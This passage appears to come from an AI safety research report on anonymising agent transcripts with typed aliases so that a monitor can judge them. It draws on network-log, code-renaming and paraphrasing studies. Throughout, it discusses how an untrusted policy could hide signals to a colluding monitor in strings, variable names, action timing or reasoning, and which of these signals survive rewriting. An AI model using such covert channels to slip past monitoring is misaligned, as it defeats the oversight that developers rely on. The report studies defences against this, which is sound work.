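However, this only works for future tasks, and only where the developer controls the agent's environment. It is also restrictive, because if a task needs a package outside the lockfile, the agent has to ask for an exception, and the policy still chooses whether to ask. Someone other than the monitor should approve such requests. Some choices can't move to trusted code at all. When the task is to research a question on the web, deciding which pages to read is the agent's job, and there may be thousands of suitable pages. Those choices still need typed aliases.

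### Evidence that nobody listed

The strongest objection to evidence attributes is that trusted code can report only facts that someone thought of beforehand. Kuenning and Miller quote Baker, a researcher who worked with file-system records that contained no path names. Baker later noticed behaviour that might have depended on file type, but could recover only part of that information. Baker wrote that leaving out the names "proved to be a mistake for me". A monitor is in a worse position than Baker was, because an attacker has a strong incentive to look for harms that the attributes don't cover.

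One reply is that trusted code can keep the original strings and reveal them to a trusted reviewer. Slagell and colleagues describe intrusion-detection systems that do this for privacy. A system administrator sees pseudonyms, and a privacy officer helps to reverse them when alerts point to suspicious behaviour. In a later version, the software reveals an identity automatically after enough suspicious events. *AnonLFI 2.0* criticises the first version of AnonLFI for relying on manual database queries, which made it impossible to control or audit who reversed a pseudonym. The reviewer's software also has to match each alias in the monitor's report, such as HOST_2, to the right original, which is harder because language models sometimes invent labels. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* counts invented labels separately for this reason.

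When the attributes are too coarse, opening aliases works well if something else in the transcript looks wrong, but badly if the missing fact was the only sign of harm, because nothing then prompts anyone to look. A colluding monitor won't trigger a review either. The developer therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the monitor, such as random checks and simple programs that read the original strings.

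Random checks take a lot of reviewer time. If an agent does the same unlisted kind of harm in 50 runs and reviewers open 2% of transcripts, they have a 64% chance of opening at least one of the 50. A company with 1,000 transcripts a day would have to open 20 of them daily, which would take 34 hours of reading at the 103 minutes per transcript that Kutasov and colleagues' annotators needed.

The reviewer also shouldn't pass the original strings back to the monitor, because this would restore the agent's choice of strings, which the aliases removed. Even if the reviewer only answers yes-or-no questions, a monitor that chooses ten of them can learn up to 10 bits about the originals. It is safer for the reviewer to decide the case directly.

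Still, keeping the originals makes a gap in the attributes much less harmful than it was for Baker. When a reviewer finds a new kind of evidence, the developer can add an attribute for it and rerun the monitor on every stored transcript. This works for facts that trusted code can compute from the string alone, such as a resemblance to a popular package name. For facts that change, such as who owned a domain on the day the agent contacted it, the developer depends on what the trusted code recorded at the time.

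## Measurements on anonymised network and software logs

Network researchers have measured how replacing strings affects detection by running the same detector on logs with and without anonymisation. They wanted to protect people's privacy from whoever reads a log, not to stop the log's writer from signalling to its reader, so most of their results concern preservation, meaning how much evidence a detector keeps.

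### Three weeks of Swiss backbone traffic

Burkhart, Brauckhoff and May (2008), in *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection*, analysed three weeks of traffic from SWITCH, the network that connects Swiss universities and research laboratories to the internet. The data contained 43.2 billion flows, which are summary records of the packets sent from one machine to another. The researchers divided the data into 2,016 intervals of 15 minutes and labelled each by hand as normal or anomalous.

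Their detector was a Kalman filter, which predicts a metric's next value from earlier values and raises an alarm when the real value is too far from the prediction. They applied it to 60 metrics, which were 15 quantities computed separately for incoming and outgoing traffic, and for TCP and UDP, the two main methods of sending data over the internet. Three of the 15 measure volume, in bytes, packets and flows. The other twelve count the different source or destination addresses, or measure how evenly the flows are spread over them, using whole addresses, the first 24 bits or the first 16 bits.

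To compare five anonymisation methods, the researchers dropped the metrics that each method would make impossible to compute. Prefix-preserving mapping, which CryptoPAn uses, allows all 60 metrics to be computed, so it matches the raw data by design. They also used it as the reference for full utility, which partly guaranteed its good result.

| Method | Metrics left | Sudden changes in volume | Scans and denial-of-service attacks | Network fluctuations |
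|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking | 12 | No loss | Detection at least halved | Almost undetectable |
| Random replacement | 28 | No loss | Better for TCP than truncation, worse for UDP | Almost undetectable |
| Truncation by 8 bits | 44 | No loss | Some loss for TCP | Little loss |
| Truncation by 16 bits | 28 | No loss | More loss for TCP | Depends on the protocol |
| Partly prefix-preserving | 44 | No loss | Almost no loss | Some loss for TCP |
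| Prefix-preserving (reference) | 60 | No loss | No loss | No loss |

(The figure for blanking is at a setting where 2% of normal intervals raise a false alarm. A scan tries many addresses in search of a way in, and a denial-of-service attack floods a machine with traffic. Network fluctuations include changes of route and some coordinated activity by hijacked machines.)

For network fluctuations, utility fell from 87% to 70% when the number of truncated bits doubled. Utility here is the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones at every threshold, not the share of fluctuations the detector caught. A score of 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing, so the detector lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

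Random replacement and 16-bit truncation leave the same number of metrics, but they suit different anomalies. Random replacement preserves the count of distinct addresses, which reveals many scans, while truncation preserves the networks they belong to, which reveals fluctuations. In one denial-of-service attack, 1.2 million additional source addresses produced a large peak, but they came from only about 5,000 networks of 256 addresses each, and the peak disappeared when Burkhart and colleagues counted networks instead of addresses. For an agent's transcript, this supports choosing which attributes to keep as evidence based on the harm in question, since neither aliases nor truncated addresses keep every useful fact.

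The evidence is narrower than the number of labelled intervals suggests. A large share of the 539 intervals with TCP scans come from a single long event, and most of the 239 with UDP fluctuations come from a single recurring one. The labels also came partly from inspecting the same kinds of metrics that the detector used, so an attack that didn't disturb those metrics could easily go unnoticed in the study.

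### How truncation affects different measurements

Burkhart, Brauckhoff and colleagues (2008) used the same traffic in *The Risk-Utility Tradeoff for IP Address Truncation* to test how truncation affects the detection of scans and denial-of-service attacks. They compared two measurements, the number of different addresses and the entropy of the traffic. Entropy is higher when flows are spread more evenly over addresses.

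Removing only 4 bits made the count of addresses inside SWITCH useless. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught fewer than half as many attacks as before. But the entropy of addresses outside SWITCH worked almost as well after truncation by 20 bits. The researchers attribute this to active addresses being much sparser outside SWITCH than inside it, so that truncation merged fewer of them and distorted the overall distribution less.

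A detector can therefore fail on anonymised data even when the data still contains the evidence. If a monitor performs worse with aliases, developers should check whether different instructions or attributes restore its accuracy before concluding that it needs the original strings.

The study also estimated the risk that a reader identifies a machine. If truncation removes x bits and a fraction A of all possible addresses is active, a reader who knows which addresses are active must guess among about 2ˣ × A candidates. About 0.08% of outside addresses were active, so removing 16 bits left around 50 candidates and a 2% chance of guessing correctly. Entropy-based detection still scored 0.97 out of 1 with those bits removed.

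This would be an excellent result for privacy, but it provides little protection against hidden signals. The reader's uncertainty comes from the 16 bits that truncation removed, and a sender can still signal with the 16 that remain. A sender able to contact any address could choose among 65,536 truncated values. An agent's task would normally allow far fewer, but the number can't be inferred from the privacy risk.

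### From large anomalies to single machines

Truncating IP addresses can hide what any one machine did while leaving an attack by a million machines detectable. To estimate this effect, Burkhart and colleagues counted how much traffic from neighbouring machines truncation would mix with that of 170 web servers.

| Bits removed | Servers with no added traffic | Servers whose traffic at least doubled |
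|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% | About 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 0% | 89% |

They concluded that when truncation merges a machine or small network with others, anomalies affecting only that machine or network would be very difficult, if not impossible, to detect accurately. An agent's harmful action is usually smaller still, perhaps a single request to a single address, so the good results for large anomalies don't show that the addresses in a transcript can be truncated safely.

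### A detector that looks for exact values

Rule-based detectors are closer to the case where one string decides the verdict. Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007), in *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, ran Snort, which compares network packets with a list of rules, on one day of simulated traffic from 1999. They then anonymised one field at a time, testing 152 combinations of field and method, and ran Snort again.

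On the raw traffic, Snort produced 81 alerts of 19 types. All five treatments of the source IP address, from blanking to prefix-preserving mapping, kept only 9 of the 81. Prefix-preserving mapping also added 1,005 false alerts, which made it the worst of the five here, although the Swiss study used it as the reference for full utility. The Swiss metrics depend only on relations between addresses, which this mapping keeps, but a Snort rule can refer to particular address values.

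Lakkaraju and Slagell concluded that the choice of field to anonymise matters more than the choice of method. Anonymising ports and IP addresses caused the largest losses, while anonymising many other fields, such as hardware addresses, made no difference.

Some replacements triggered false alerts. Several methods changed every TCP port to 0, and Snort has a rule against traffic on port 0. Two of these methods raised the number of alerts to 923,033 when applied to the destination port. Random port numbers produced only 18 alerts, but these included few of the original ones. A monitor could likewise raise a false alarm if trusted code replaced a host with a strange but realistic address. An obvious label such as HOST_1, explained in the monitor's instructions, is less likely to mislead it.

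The study treats Snort's alerts on the raw traffic as correct, so it measures agreement with those alerts rather than accuracy. For agents, developers can avoid this kind of loss by running a program like Snort on the original strings and giving the monitor the resulting alerts as evidence attributes.

### Software logs

Software logs are closer to transcripts than network logs are, because they contain commands, paths and user names. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) reports a survey in which 87% of industry professionals considered IP addresses sensitive enough to need anonymisation. More than half said the same of host names and file paths. Asked how anonymisation affects the usefulness of logs, 33.3% called the effect moderate and 38.1% called it significant. These are opinions, but they show that privacy rules tend to apply to the strings a monitor needs most.

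*Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits* (2017) covers 13 months of logs from the Taurus supercomputer. About 35% of the terms were sensitive, but after anonymisation about 90% of the entries no longer had a useful meaning. Another 5% contained no variable terms, and the remaining 5% had variable terms but stayed informative. The share of text that a treatment replaces is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it destroys.

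Some detectors work without that meaning. *Anomaly Detection in High Performance Computers* (2019) describes a tool that replaces the variable parts of each log entry with constants and then hashes the result. In its example, three commands from two users all become `66dc2742`, although one runs a program called `check`, another runs `lm1` and the third starts a set of hourly jobs. The hash preserves the kind of event, which is what the anomaly detection needs. It would remove any signal hidden in the choice of program, but a monitor couldn't distinguish a program that makes backups from one that deletes them.

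Consistent pseudonyms are a compromise between hashing whole entries and leaving them readable. *Proteus* justifies them with the principle that "analysis requires linkage, not recovery". An investigator needs to know that two events involve the same account, but not the account's real name. The principle works well for tracing an intruder through a log, but it fails when the identity is the evidence, as with a misspelled package name or an address outside the company.

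### Masked logs and language models

Masking is already common where language models read logs. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, lists masking identifiers, secrets and tokens among the usual precautions, along with sending the model only a small extract of the logs.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* shows that models can investigate attacks in a masked database. Its designers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, collected 57 tables of security logs and generated questions whose answers require evidence from several tables. To find personal data, they showed a language model five random values from each column, checked the suspect columns with further prompts and had experts review the list. A program replaced addresses and other strings that had a recognisable format with random strings in the same format. A language model invented substitutes for the rest, such as "Javier" for "John".

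The designers stored every replacement in a dictionary and used the same dictionary for all the tables, so a query can still join a login record to an email record by IP address. IP addresses made up about 95% of the distinct values they replaced. But a random substitute loses facts about the original address, such as its owner. A permanent dictionary also leaves every choice between strings visible, just as the permanent key discussed earlier does.

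The best model in the published results, Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded), scored 0.606 out of 1, where a wrong final answer can still earn partial credit. This shows that masked logs can support a long investigation. It doesn't show how much masking lowered the score, because the main experiments compare models, prompts and database contents rather than masked and original strings.

One of those comparisons is relevant to evidence attributes because it includes alerts from security software, which are also facts that ordinary programs have extracted from detailed records. GPT-4o scored 0.213 with only the raw logs, 0.260 with the logs and the alerts, and 0.459 with only the alerts. The comparison favours the alerts, though, because the designers built the questions from the alert tables. An attack that no rule had detected would be missing from those tables.

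#### When an attacker changes the name

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two cases in which a tool's name may have affected whether language models detected an attack. In one set of logs, an attacker used a password-stealing tool under its known name, `WinBrute.exe`, and every model in the study detected it. In another, the attacker renamed a tool called drakon to `/tmp/vUgefal`, and the models missed it. The attacks and logs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name, but it suggests that models rely partly on recognising strings. Replacing names with aliases would remove this clue even when the attacker hadn't renamed the tool.

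The researchers then built a system that selects suspicious periods, gathers related events and tells the model what is normal on the machines. On the logs with the renamed tool, it found 15 of the 47 malicious items, such as processes and files, with no false alarms. Behaviour can therefore partly replace a revealing name. On another set, the system missed 55 of 123 malicious items, and 50 of those were associated with the same incomplete command, `/home/admin/profile`. Aliases may cause similar misses if they hide the file or address that makes an ordinary command suspicious.

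Exact strings can also mislead a model. In a third set of logs, the system flagged a Windows process, `svchost.exe`, because the model wrongly judged that the outside addresses the process contacted were abnormal. A reliable attribute describing those addresses might have prevented the false alarm.

#### Whether the older measurements carry over

A language model can use its training knowledge of attack tools to recognise an attack, but may lose that advantage when an alias replaces a tool's name. It can also infer from the surrounding commands what a masked string probably was. Burkhart and colleagues' statistical detector can do neither, so the older measurements could underestimate or overestimate how much aliases would impair a language model monitor.

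*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compares different types of detector on 75 made-up scenarios of normal, borderline and suspicious logins. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, missed 11.8% of the anomalies. Wazuh, which uses rules, missed 68.6%, and the statistical detector in OpenSearch missed 74.5%. The language model received a description of the behaviour in each scenario and seven cues to consider. This suggests that a description written by trusted code may be enough for some judgements, at least when people know beforehand which cues matter. The study didn't test any of the detectors with identifiers missing.

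### Planted traffic

Attacks that plant recognisable traffic in a log, like the one Kuenning and Miller describe, are the closest measured parallel to a policy and a monitor that cooperate. The attacker writes the traffic and later reads the anonymised log. The anonymiser changes the log in between, as a program that treats transcripts would between the policy and the monitor.

Brekne, Arnes and Oslebo (2005), in *Anonymization of IP Traffic Monitoring Data*, combined planted packets with frequency analysis to recover individual addresses anonymised by two prefix-preserving schemes. Burkhart and colleagues report that replacing addresses with simple numbers doesn't prevent such attacks either. They recommend truncation because it merges a machine's traffic with its neighbours'. But *The role of network trace anonymization under attack* (2010) reports that planting traffic on a live backbone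 network was not difficult, and describes aggregation, randomisation and coarser fields as "not particularly effective" countermeasures. Longer patterns also helped the attacker.

These attacks work because the attacker can recognise the planted traffic by features that the anonymiser left unchanged, such as its timing. Similarly, even if every URL and path in a transcript were replaced perfectly, the number, order and size of the agent's actions would stay the same, and a long task gives the policy more room to form a pattern with them.

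Collusion is easier than these attacks in some ways. A colluding monitor only has to recognise the signal, whereas someone who plants traffic must also use it to identify real machines. The attacker also has to find the pattern among millions of flows, while a monitor may read one short transcript at a time. But collusion may be harder in another way, because the attacker designs the pattern in advance and knows exactly what to look for, while a policy and a monitor may have had no opportunity to agree on one.

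A defence that works for network traffic may also be unsuitable for transcripts. *Anonymization of network traces data through condensation-based differential privacy* reports that its method protected the original data even against planted traffic. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the published result. This is useful for studying overall traffic, but a monitor has to notice a single record that shows a theft.

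Developers can remove more from a transcript than network operators can remove from a traffic log, because developers don't have to serve researchers with many different questions. Timestamps are a good candidate for removal. In Lakkaraju and Slagell's tests, shifting all the times by the same random amount left all 81 alerts unchanged, but replacing the times with consecutive numbers raised the total to 399. A monitor that sees only the order of an agent's actions may also misjudge their speed, so trusted code should report separately if an agent acts unusually fast.

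## Experiments with language models that copy, rewrite and judge exact strings

Trusted code either copies a string exactly or fails in a way that a second program can detect. A language model that paraphrases a transcript has to regenerate every string piece by piece, and an IP address with a wrong digit looks as normal as the correct one.

### Copying strings without errors

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models by giving them lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers and asking for Python code containing all of them. The numbers in the paper's sample prompts have 28 digits each, a little under half the length of the digest in the example transcript. Each model tried each list length 200 times. A run counted as perfect only if every number appeared in the output exactly as given.

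Models copied lists of 100 numbers perfectly in 41% of runs. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers correctly in every run, for a total of 20,000 numbers, but it copied an average of only 74% of the numbers in a list of 300 and 36% in a list of 500. Good results on short transcripts are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on long ones.

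Many of the failures were crude enough for a simple check to catch. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of the right numbers. The best runs with 500 numbers ended at around 270, possibly because of a limit on output length. A single altered digit is more dangerous for a monitor, but the study doesn't count such errors separately. The study also used weaker models than a developer would now choose for rewriting.

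Even rare errors add up over a long transcript. If a model copies each string correctly with probability 99.9%, and its errors are independent, it copies all 300 strings in a transcript correctly with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The monitor would then receive at least one miscopied string in about a quarter of such transcripts.

Repeated editing damages a document more than a single copy does. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography. They paired each edit with an instruction to undo it, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (all since superseded) had lost 19% to 29% of the content.

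After the first two edits, the same three models had lost only 3% to 6%. That loss is a better guide to paraphrasing, because a paraphraser normally rewrites a transcript once. Rewording is probably also easier than reorganising a ledger. Python files were an exception to the general damage, and 17 of the 19 models edited them almost without loss, which is encouraging for transcripts because commands look more like code than like a ledger.

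Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that products can reduce such damage by checking the work between steps. Tool access alone didn't help. When Laban and colleagues let four models edit files and run code, the models lost an average of 6 percentage points more.

Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact copying and checking to ordinary programs. For a transcript, trusted code could replace each string with an alias, let the model rewrite the surrounding prose, and then confirm that every alias appears as often as before. This count would catch a missing or invented alias, but not a swap of HOST_1 and HOST_2. If one of those hosts is outside the company, a swap could make a harmless upload look like theft, or the reverse. A safer design gives the model only the agent's prose and has trusted code pass the commands and tool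 outputs to the monitor separately.

### Short aliases in place of long identifiers

Aliases may also help an honest monitor refer to strings correctly. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale, who writes for the software company Boundary, tested a model on UUIDs, the long random identifiers that programs use to label records. A typical UUID takes 24 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), while any number below 1,000 takes one.

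Claude Haiku had to group 200 items under 100 identifiers. With UUIDs, it made 29 errors in one run and 68 in another. These were misspelled identifiers, missing identifiers and wrong totals. When a program first replaced the UUIDs with short numbers, the model made 5 and 6 errors. On a task half the size, it made 2 to 4 errors with either kind of identifier. The more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 100% with numbers and 80% with UUIDs.

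Boundary, a vendor, ran this test twice per method and was considering building the replacement into its own product. No academic study seems to have repeated the test. The result fits Haque and colleagues' finding that models have trouble reproducing many long, unpredictable strings. The result applies most directly to a monitor that has to name the suspicious host or file in its report. Hale notes that tasks where a model only reads identifiers may need a different approach.

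Replacing a name everywhere in a text can also change unrelated words. *ALIAS* (2026) tests models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems should behave, after a program has renamed the identifiers. Those identifiers are often common words, so replacing them throughout the accompanying descriptions would have caused this problem. In the example transcript, a program that replaced `mirror` everywhere would turn "mirror the settings" into "HOST_2 the settings". Trusted code should therefore replace a string only where it acts as a host, path or package name.

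*ALIAS* also shows how often the surrounding text can reveal the name that an alias replaced. The original descriptions contained the words in 219 of the domain-related names. After renaming, the descriptions still contained those words for 199 of the 219 names (91%).

### Signals that survive a rewrite

*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks* shows on a small scale how signals in strings survive a rewriter that does not change those strings. It studies markers that an investigator plants in text an agent will read, so that the company hosting the agent's model can later find the conversation in its records.

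Each of 200 artificial chats contained a reference code and two or three style markers, such as a tone of urgency. A rewriter then paraphrased the text with instructions to keep codes, names and dates verbatim. All 200 codes survived. A detector that required two style markers recognised 47.5% of the chats that started with two and 78.5% of those that started with three.

The codes survived because the instructions protected them, so the result doesn't show that codes survive paraphrasing in general. But a developer who wants to preserve evidence would give the same instructions, and the rewriter would then preserve a signal hidden in a string just as well. The style markers may have survived more often than reported, because the detector only looked for keywords.

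Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, planted exact strings in web pages and passed the pages through ordinary processing. When a language model extracted the text, more than 60% of the planted strings survived in each of the eight best visible positions. This would be a poor result for a transcript, because the model dropped some strings that might have been evidence and kept most of those that might have been hidden signals.

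Chocron and colleagues also tried removing the strings. Their agent, which used the small model Qwen 3.5-9B, had to solve 15 security puzzles on test websites. One filter removed anything that looked like a tracking identifier, with instructions to keep whatever the agent needed, but the agent's success rate still fell from 46% to 27%. A second filter, which searched specifically for the planted markers, reduced it to 9%. The filters evidently removed useful content they had instructions to keep. A monitor might lose less than an agent, because it only needs to judge exact strings and does not have to act on them.

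In a separate test on conversations, a rewriter replaced style markers from a known list. A detector still recognised 85% of the conversations, down from 100%, and the rewriter lost 27% of the numbers and made the messages about twice as long. Rewriting a text to remove a signal from its style can therefore destroy exact evidence.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of loss in summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide one fact about each applicant in six ways, two each in the formatting, wording and meaning of the summary. A reader trained on the same signals made the right decision every time when the summaries were not paraphrased. A mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. An aggressive one weakened all four signals in formatting and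 wording, but the reader still scored 95% and 100% with the two in meaning.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the facts in 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. It changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", and once relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number. Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of paraphrasing by giving a separate model summaries without any hidden signal. After aggressive paraphrasing, the model accepted 74% of the applications it should have accepted, up from 71%, but rejected only 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%. The paraphraser had often blurred the details that counted against an applicant. If the same thing happened in transcripts, a monitor would let through more harmful actions.

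Signals can also be hidden in the choice of reasoning steps. Zhou and May found in *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) that these signals survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in keywords do. When they told the rewriter which feature of the reasoning to flatten, the share of hidden messages that a reader could fully recover was 58 to 72 percentage points lower than after standard paraphrasing, though some messages still got through.

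Trusted code has the same advantage when it works from an explicit list of equivalent strings, and it applies the same rule every time.

### Signals in variable names

Agents make up many of the names in the code they write. Renaming a variable from `total` to `amount` doesn't change what the program does, so variable names can carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that shows where a text or program came from. An agent could also choose names to send a signal to a monitor.

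*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) suggests that a model's rewrite would not reliably remove such a pattern. When Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from scrambled code, it kept names that were plausible but wrong. The experiment did not test watermarks, but there would be even less reason to change a watermark's names, since they would be correct as well as plausible.

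A renaming program is more dependable. If it names the variables `var_1`, `var_2` and so on in order of appearance, two programs that differ only in their variable names become identical, and a watermark carried by the names alone disappears. The policy can still vary the number of variables and the order in which it introduces them.

*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of renaming to prepare JavaScript packages for a language model that decides whether they are malicious. The renaming is meant to shorten files and stop attackers from filling them with long, meaningless names, so it replaces only identifiers above a certain length. Even a one-letter lowercase name can carry up to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a treatment meant to remove signals would have to rename every variable.

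Their program also shortens long pieces of text, but it keeps the first 48 characters and the last 8 of a URL because the host may be evidence. A host name can be longer than 48 characters, so a treatment for transcripts should identify the host first and then keep all of it or replace it with a typed alias. The policy also still has a lot of choice over the 56 characters that remain.

### What models lose when names disappear

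*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models rely on names in code by renaming classes, methods and variables without changing what the programs did. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names. After the renaming, it described the program line by line, as updates to a grid, without identifying the game.

Across a collection of realistic classes called ClassEval, GPT-4o's summaries scored 87 out of 100 with the original names and 59 without them. DeepSeek V3's fell from 88 to 77. Summaries of programs from coding competitions lost less than 6 points with any of the four models, and Llama 4 Maverick's improved slightly. Those programs mostly have short, generic names to begin with, and their purpose is clear from the algorithm. (GPT-4o also graded the summaries.)

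This difference matters for monitors. An agent that deletes 10,000 files may look harmful whatever the files are called, but when an agent copies one file to one server, a monitor has to judge the purpose almost entirely from the file and server names.

The researchers also compared four kinds of replacement by asking models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on names. The table shows the average loss on the first attempt over four models, calculated from the researchers' results.

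| Replacement names | Realistic classes | Competition programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels, such as `var1` | 3.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Strings that are hard to tell apart | 9.3 points | 14.1 points |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 1.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Misleading names | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

The test used only 37 classes and 96 competition programs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But strings that are hard to tell apart, such as long rows of similar characters, caused the largest loss on both sets. This is a reason to prefer aliases like HOST_1 and FILE_2 over the long hashed labels that many log anonymisers produce.

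Familiar names seem to help models recall what they have seen before, so some of the loss may have little to do with understanding. When the researchers changed the programs' inputs, models sometimes gave the output for the old input, apparently from memory. Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine competition programs with their original names, but for five when the names were hard to tell apart. Such recall can help a monitor recognise a known attack tool, but it can also lead the monitor to answer confidently about the wrong program.

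Removing names can improve a model's judgement. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise which algorithm a piece of code used. Giving the identifiers random names raised the models' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 3 to 10 points. The original names may have misled the models. For example, a method called `sort` might not contain the sorting algorithm they were looking for.

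Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much misleading names harm model performance. The effect was relatively small for Le and colleagues' models, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* cites earlier work in which misleading names harmed the performance of smaller code models more than random strings did. An untrusted policy can deliberately choose misleading names. Neutral aliases would remove that option, but they would also remove any information the monitor could have got from honest names.

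How well an alias works may also depend on which properties it keeps. *AlienLM* (2026) replaces the words of a text with other words from a model's vocabulary, to hide the text from the company that runs the model. It tends to replace numbers with numbers of roughly similar size, which may be one reason it worked much better than random replacement on mathematical tasks. This gives some support to aliases that show a relevant property of what they stand for, such as its type or owner.

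### Renaming in security tests

In work on finding security flaws, renaming is usually an attacker's method. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) classes replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones as a one-way change, meaning that the original names can't be worked out from the new ones. A reviewer therefore needs the stored originals to find out what an alias stands for.

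*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested detectors of malicious Python packages after a program replaced identifiers with random 32-character strings.

| Detector | How it works | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model describes the behaviour, then compares it with expert reports | −2.5 points |
| SocketAI | A language model reads the code | −6.2 points |
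| MalGuard | Machine learning on measured features | −7 to −15 points |
| SAP-RF | Machine learning on measured features | −23.2 points |

The language models' performance fell least. A name like `execute_backdoor` reveals that a function is malicious, but the operations inside the function remain after renaming. IntelGuard may have lost little because its descriptions focus on what the code does. A monitor could similarly describe each action in a transcript and then judge the description. The paper attributes the machine-learning detectors' larger losses to features such as the randomness of the names, whose values moved far outside the range in the detectors' training data.

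Another detector in the study, Bandit4Mal, became 26 points more accurate after renaming, but its false alarm rate rose from 11% to 55%. Developers who test aliases on a monitor should therefore measure false alarms and missed attacks separately, since overall accuracy can rise even when one of them gets much worse.

The program by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues is the closest to an aliasing scheme applied before a language model judge reads the text. They tested it on 512 large package files, 166 of them malicious. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, the program cut the share of malicious files missed from 34.3% to 24.1%. The share fell to 15.7% when the judge also read the three most suspicious parts of any file that was still too long. False alarms rose from zero to 0.9%.

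Most of this gain probably came from making the files short enough for the judge to read. It could read only about 70% of the original files, and the researchers counted the rest as judged harmless. After processing, with the extra step for the longest files, it could read all of them. The program also decoded hidden code and removed irrelevant parts, so the results don't show how much shorter names and text contributed to accuracy. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues warn that this step may hide some behaviour.

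These security tests mainly replaced names invented by programmers, which are also the strings in a transcript that can be replaced with the least loss of evidence. They left other evidence in place, such as the operations a program performs. The small losses therefore don't show that a monitor could do without the names of hosts, packages or sensitive files.

### Noticing one changed character

Language models read text as tokens rather than letters. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter `_0x50e6` takes six. A misspelled name often breaks into different tokens from the correct one, which might make the misspelling stand out or make its resemblance to the real name harder to see. The misspelled package names that attackers register are only one or two edits away from real ones, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

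*Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025) tested small open models on deceptive domain names. The smallest models (1 billion and 3 billion parameters) did poorly without special training. A trained model correctly flagged `ihg-hotels.com` and `dellsupport.com`, but it also flagged `duke-energy.com`, the real address of an energy company.

Closer reading wouldn't prevent this kind of false alarm. Both `ihg-hotels.com` and `duke-energy.com` combine a company's name, a hyphen and a word for its business, and nothing in the spelling shows that one is false and the other genuine. A monitor needs information about who owns the domain. A large model may have learned who owns famous domains, but an attribute from trusted code would also cover a small supplier's domain or one registered last week.

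*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a coding model on ten requests, each naming a made-up package. Some of the names, such as `torchvisionx`, resembled those of real packages. The model used only one of the ten names as requested. In three cases it chose a similar name, such as `fastyaml` for `fastyamlparser`, and in six it switched to real packages, including `torchvision` and `openrouter`.

This habit protects someone about to install a package, but a model that rewrote transcripts would erase a warning sign if it corrected `torchvisionx` to `torchvision`. The experiment tested a model that writes code, so it doesn't show how often a model rewriting transcripts would make this change.

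None of these experiments measures how often a current frontier model overlooks a single changed character in a long transcript. Developers could measure this with pairs of transcripts that differ only in one letter of a package name or domain, varying where the name appears. The tests should include names the model doesn't know, because a misspelling of a famous package is easier to notice than one changed letter in an internal host name. Until someone runs such tests, a program that compares each name with a list is the safer choice, because its accuracy doesn't fall as the transcript gets longer.

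### The steganographic gap

To test whether a treatment removes signals, developers need to measure how much a hidden signal helps a reader who understands it. Anwar and colleagues propose a measure called the steganographic gap, which compares two readers of the same text. The receiver can decode hidden content, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

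Both readers answer the same question, chosen by whoever runs the test. Each answers it once with the text and once without. The difference is the reader's gain, written I:

I = (score with the text) − (score without the text)

The gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the text's useful information that only the receiver can use:

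Δ / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained small models to follow a series of coin flips while using code words in their reasoning. Reading this reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned half the code words gained 0.37. The gap was 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap was 0.15 / 0.52 = 0.29. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of the code words.

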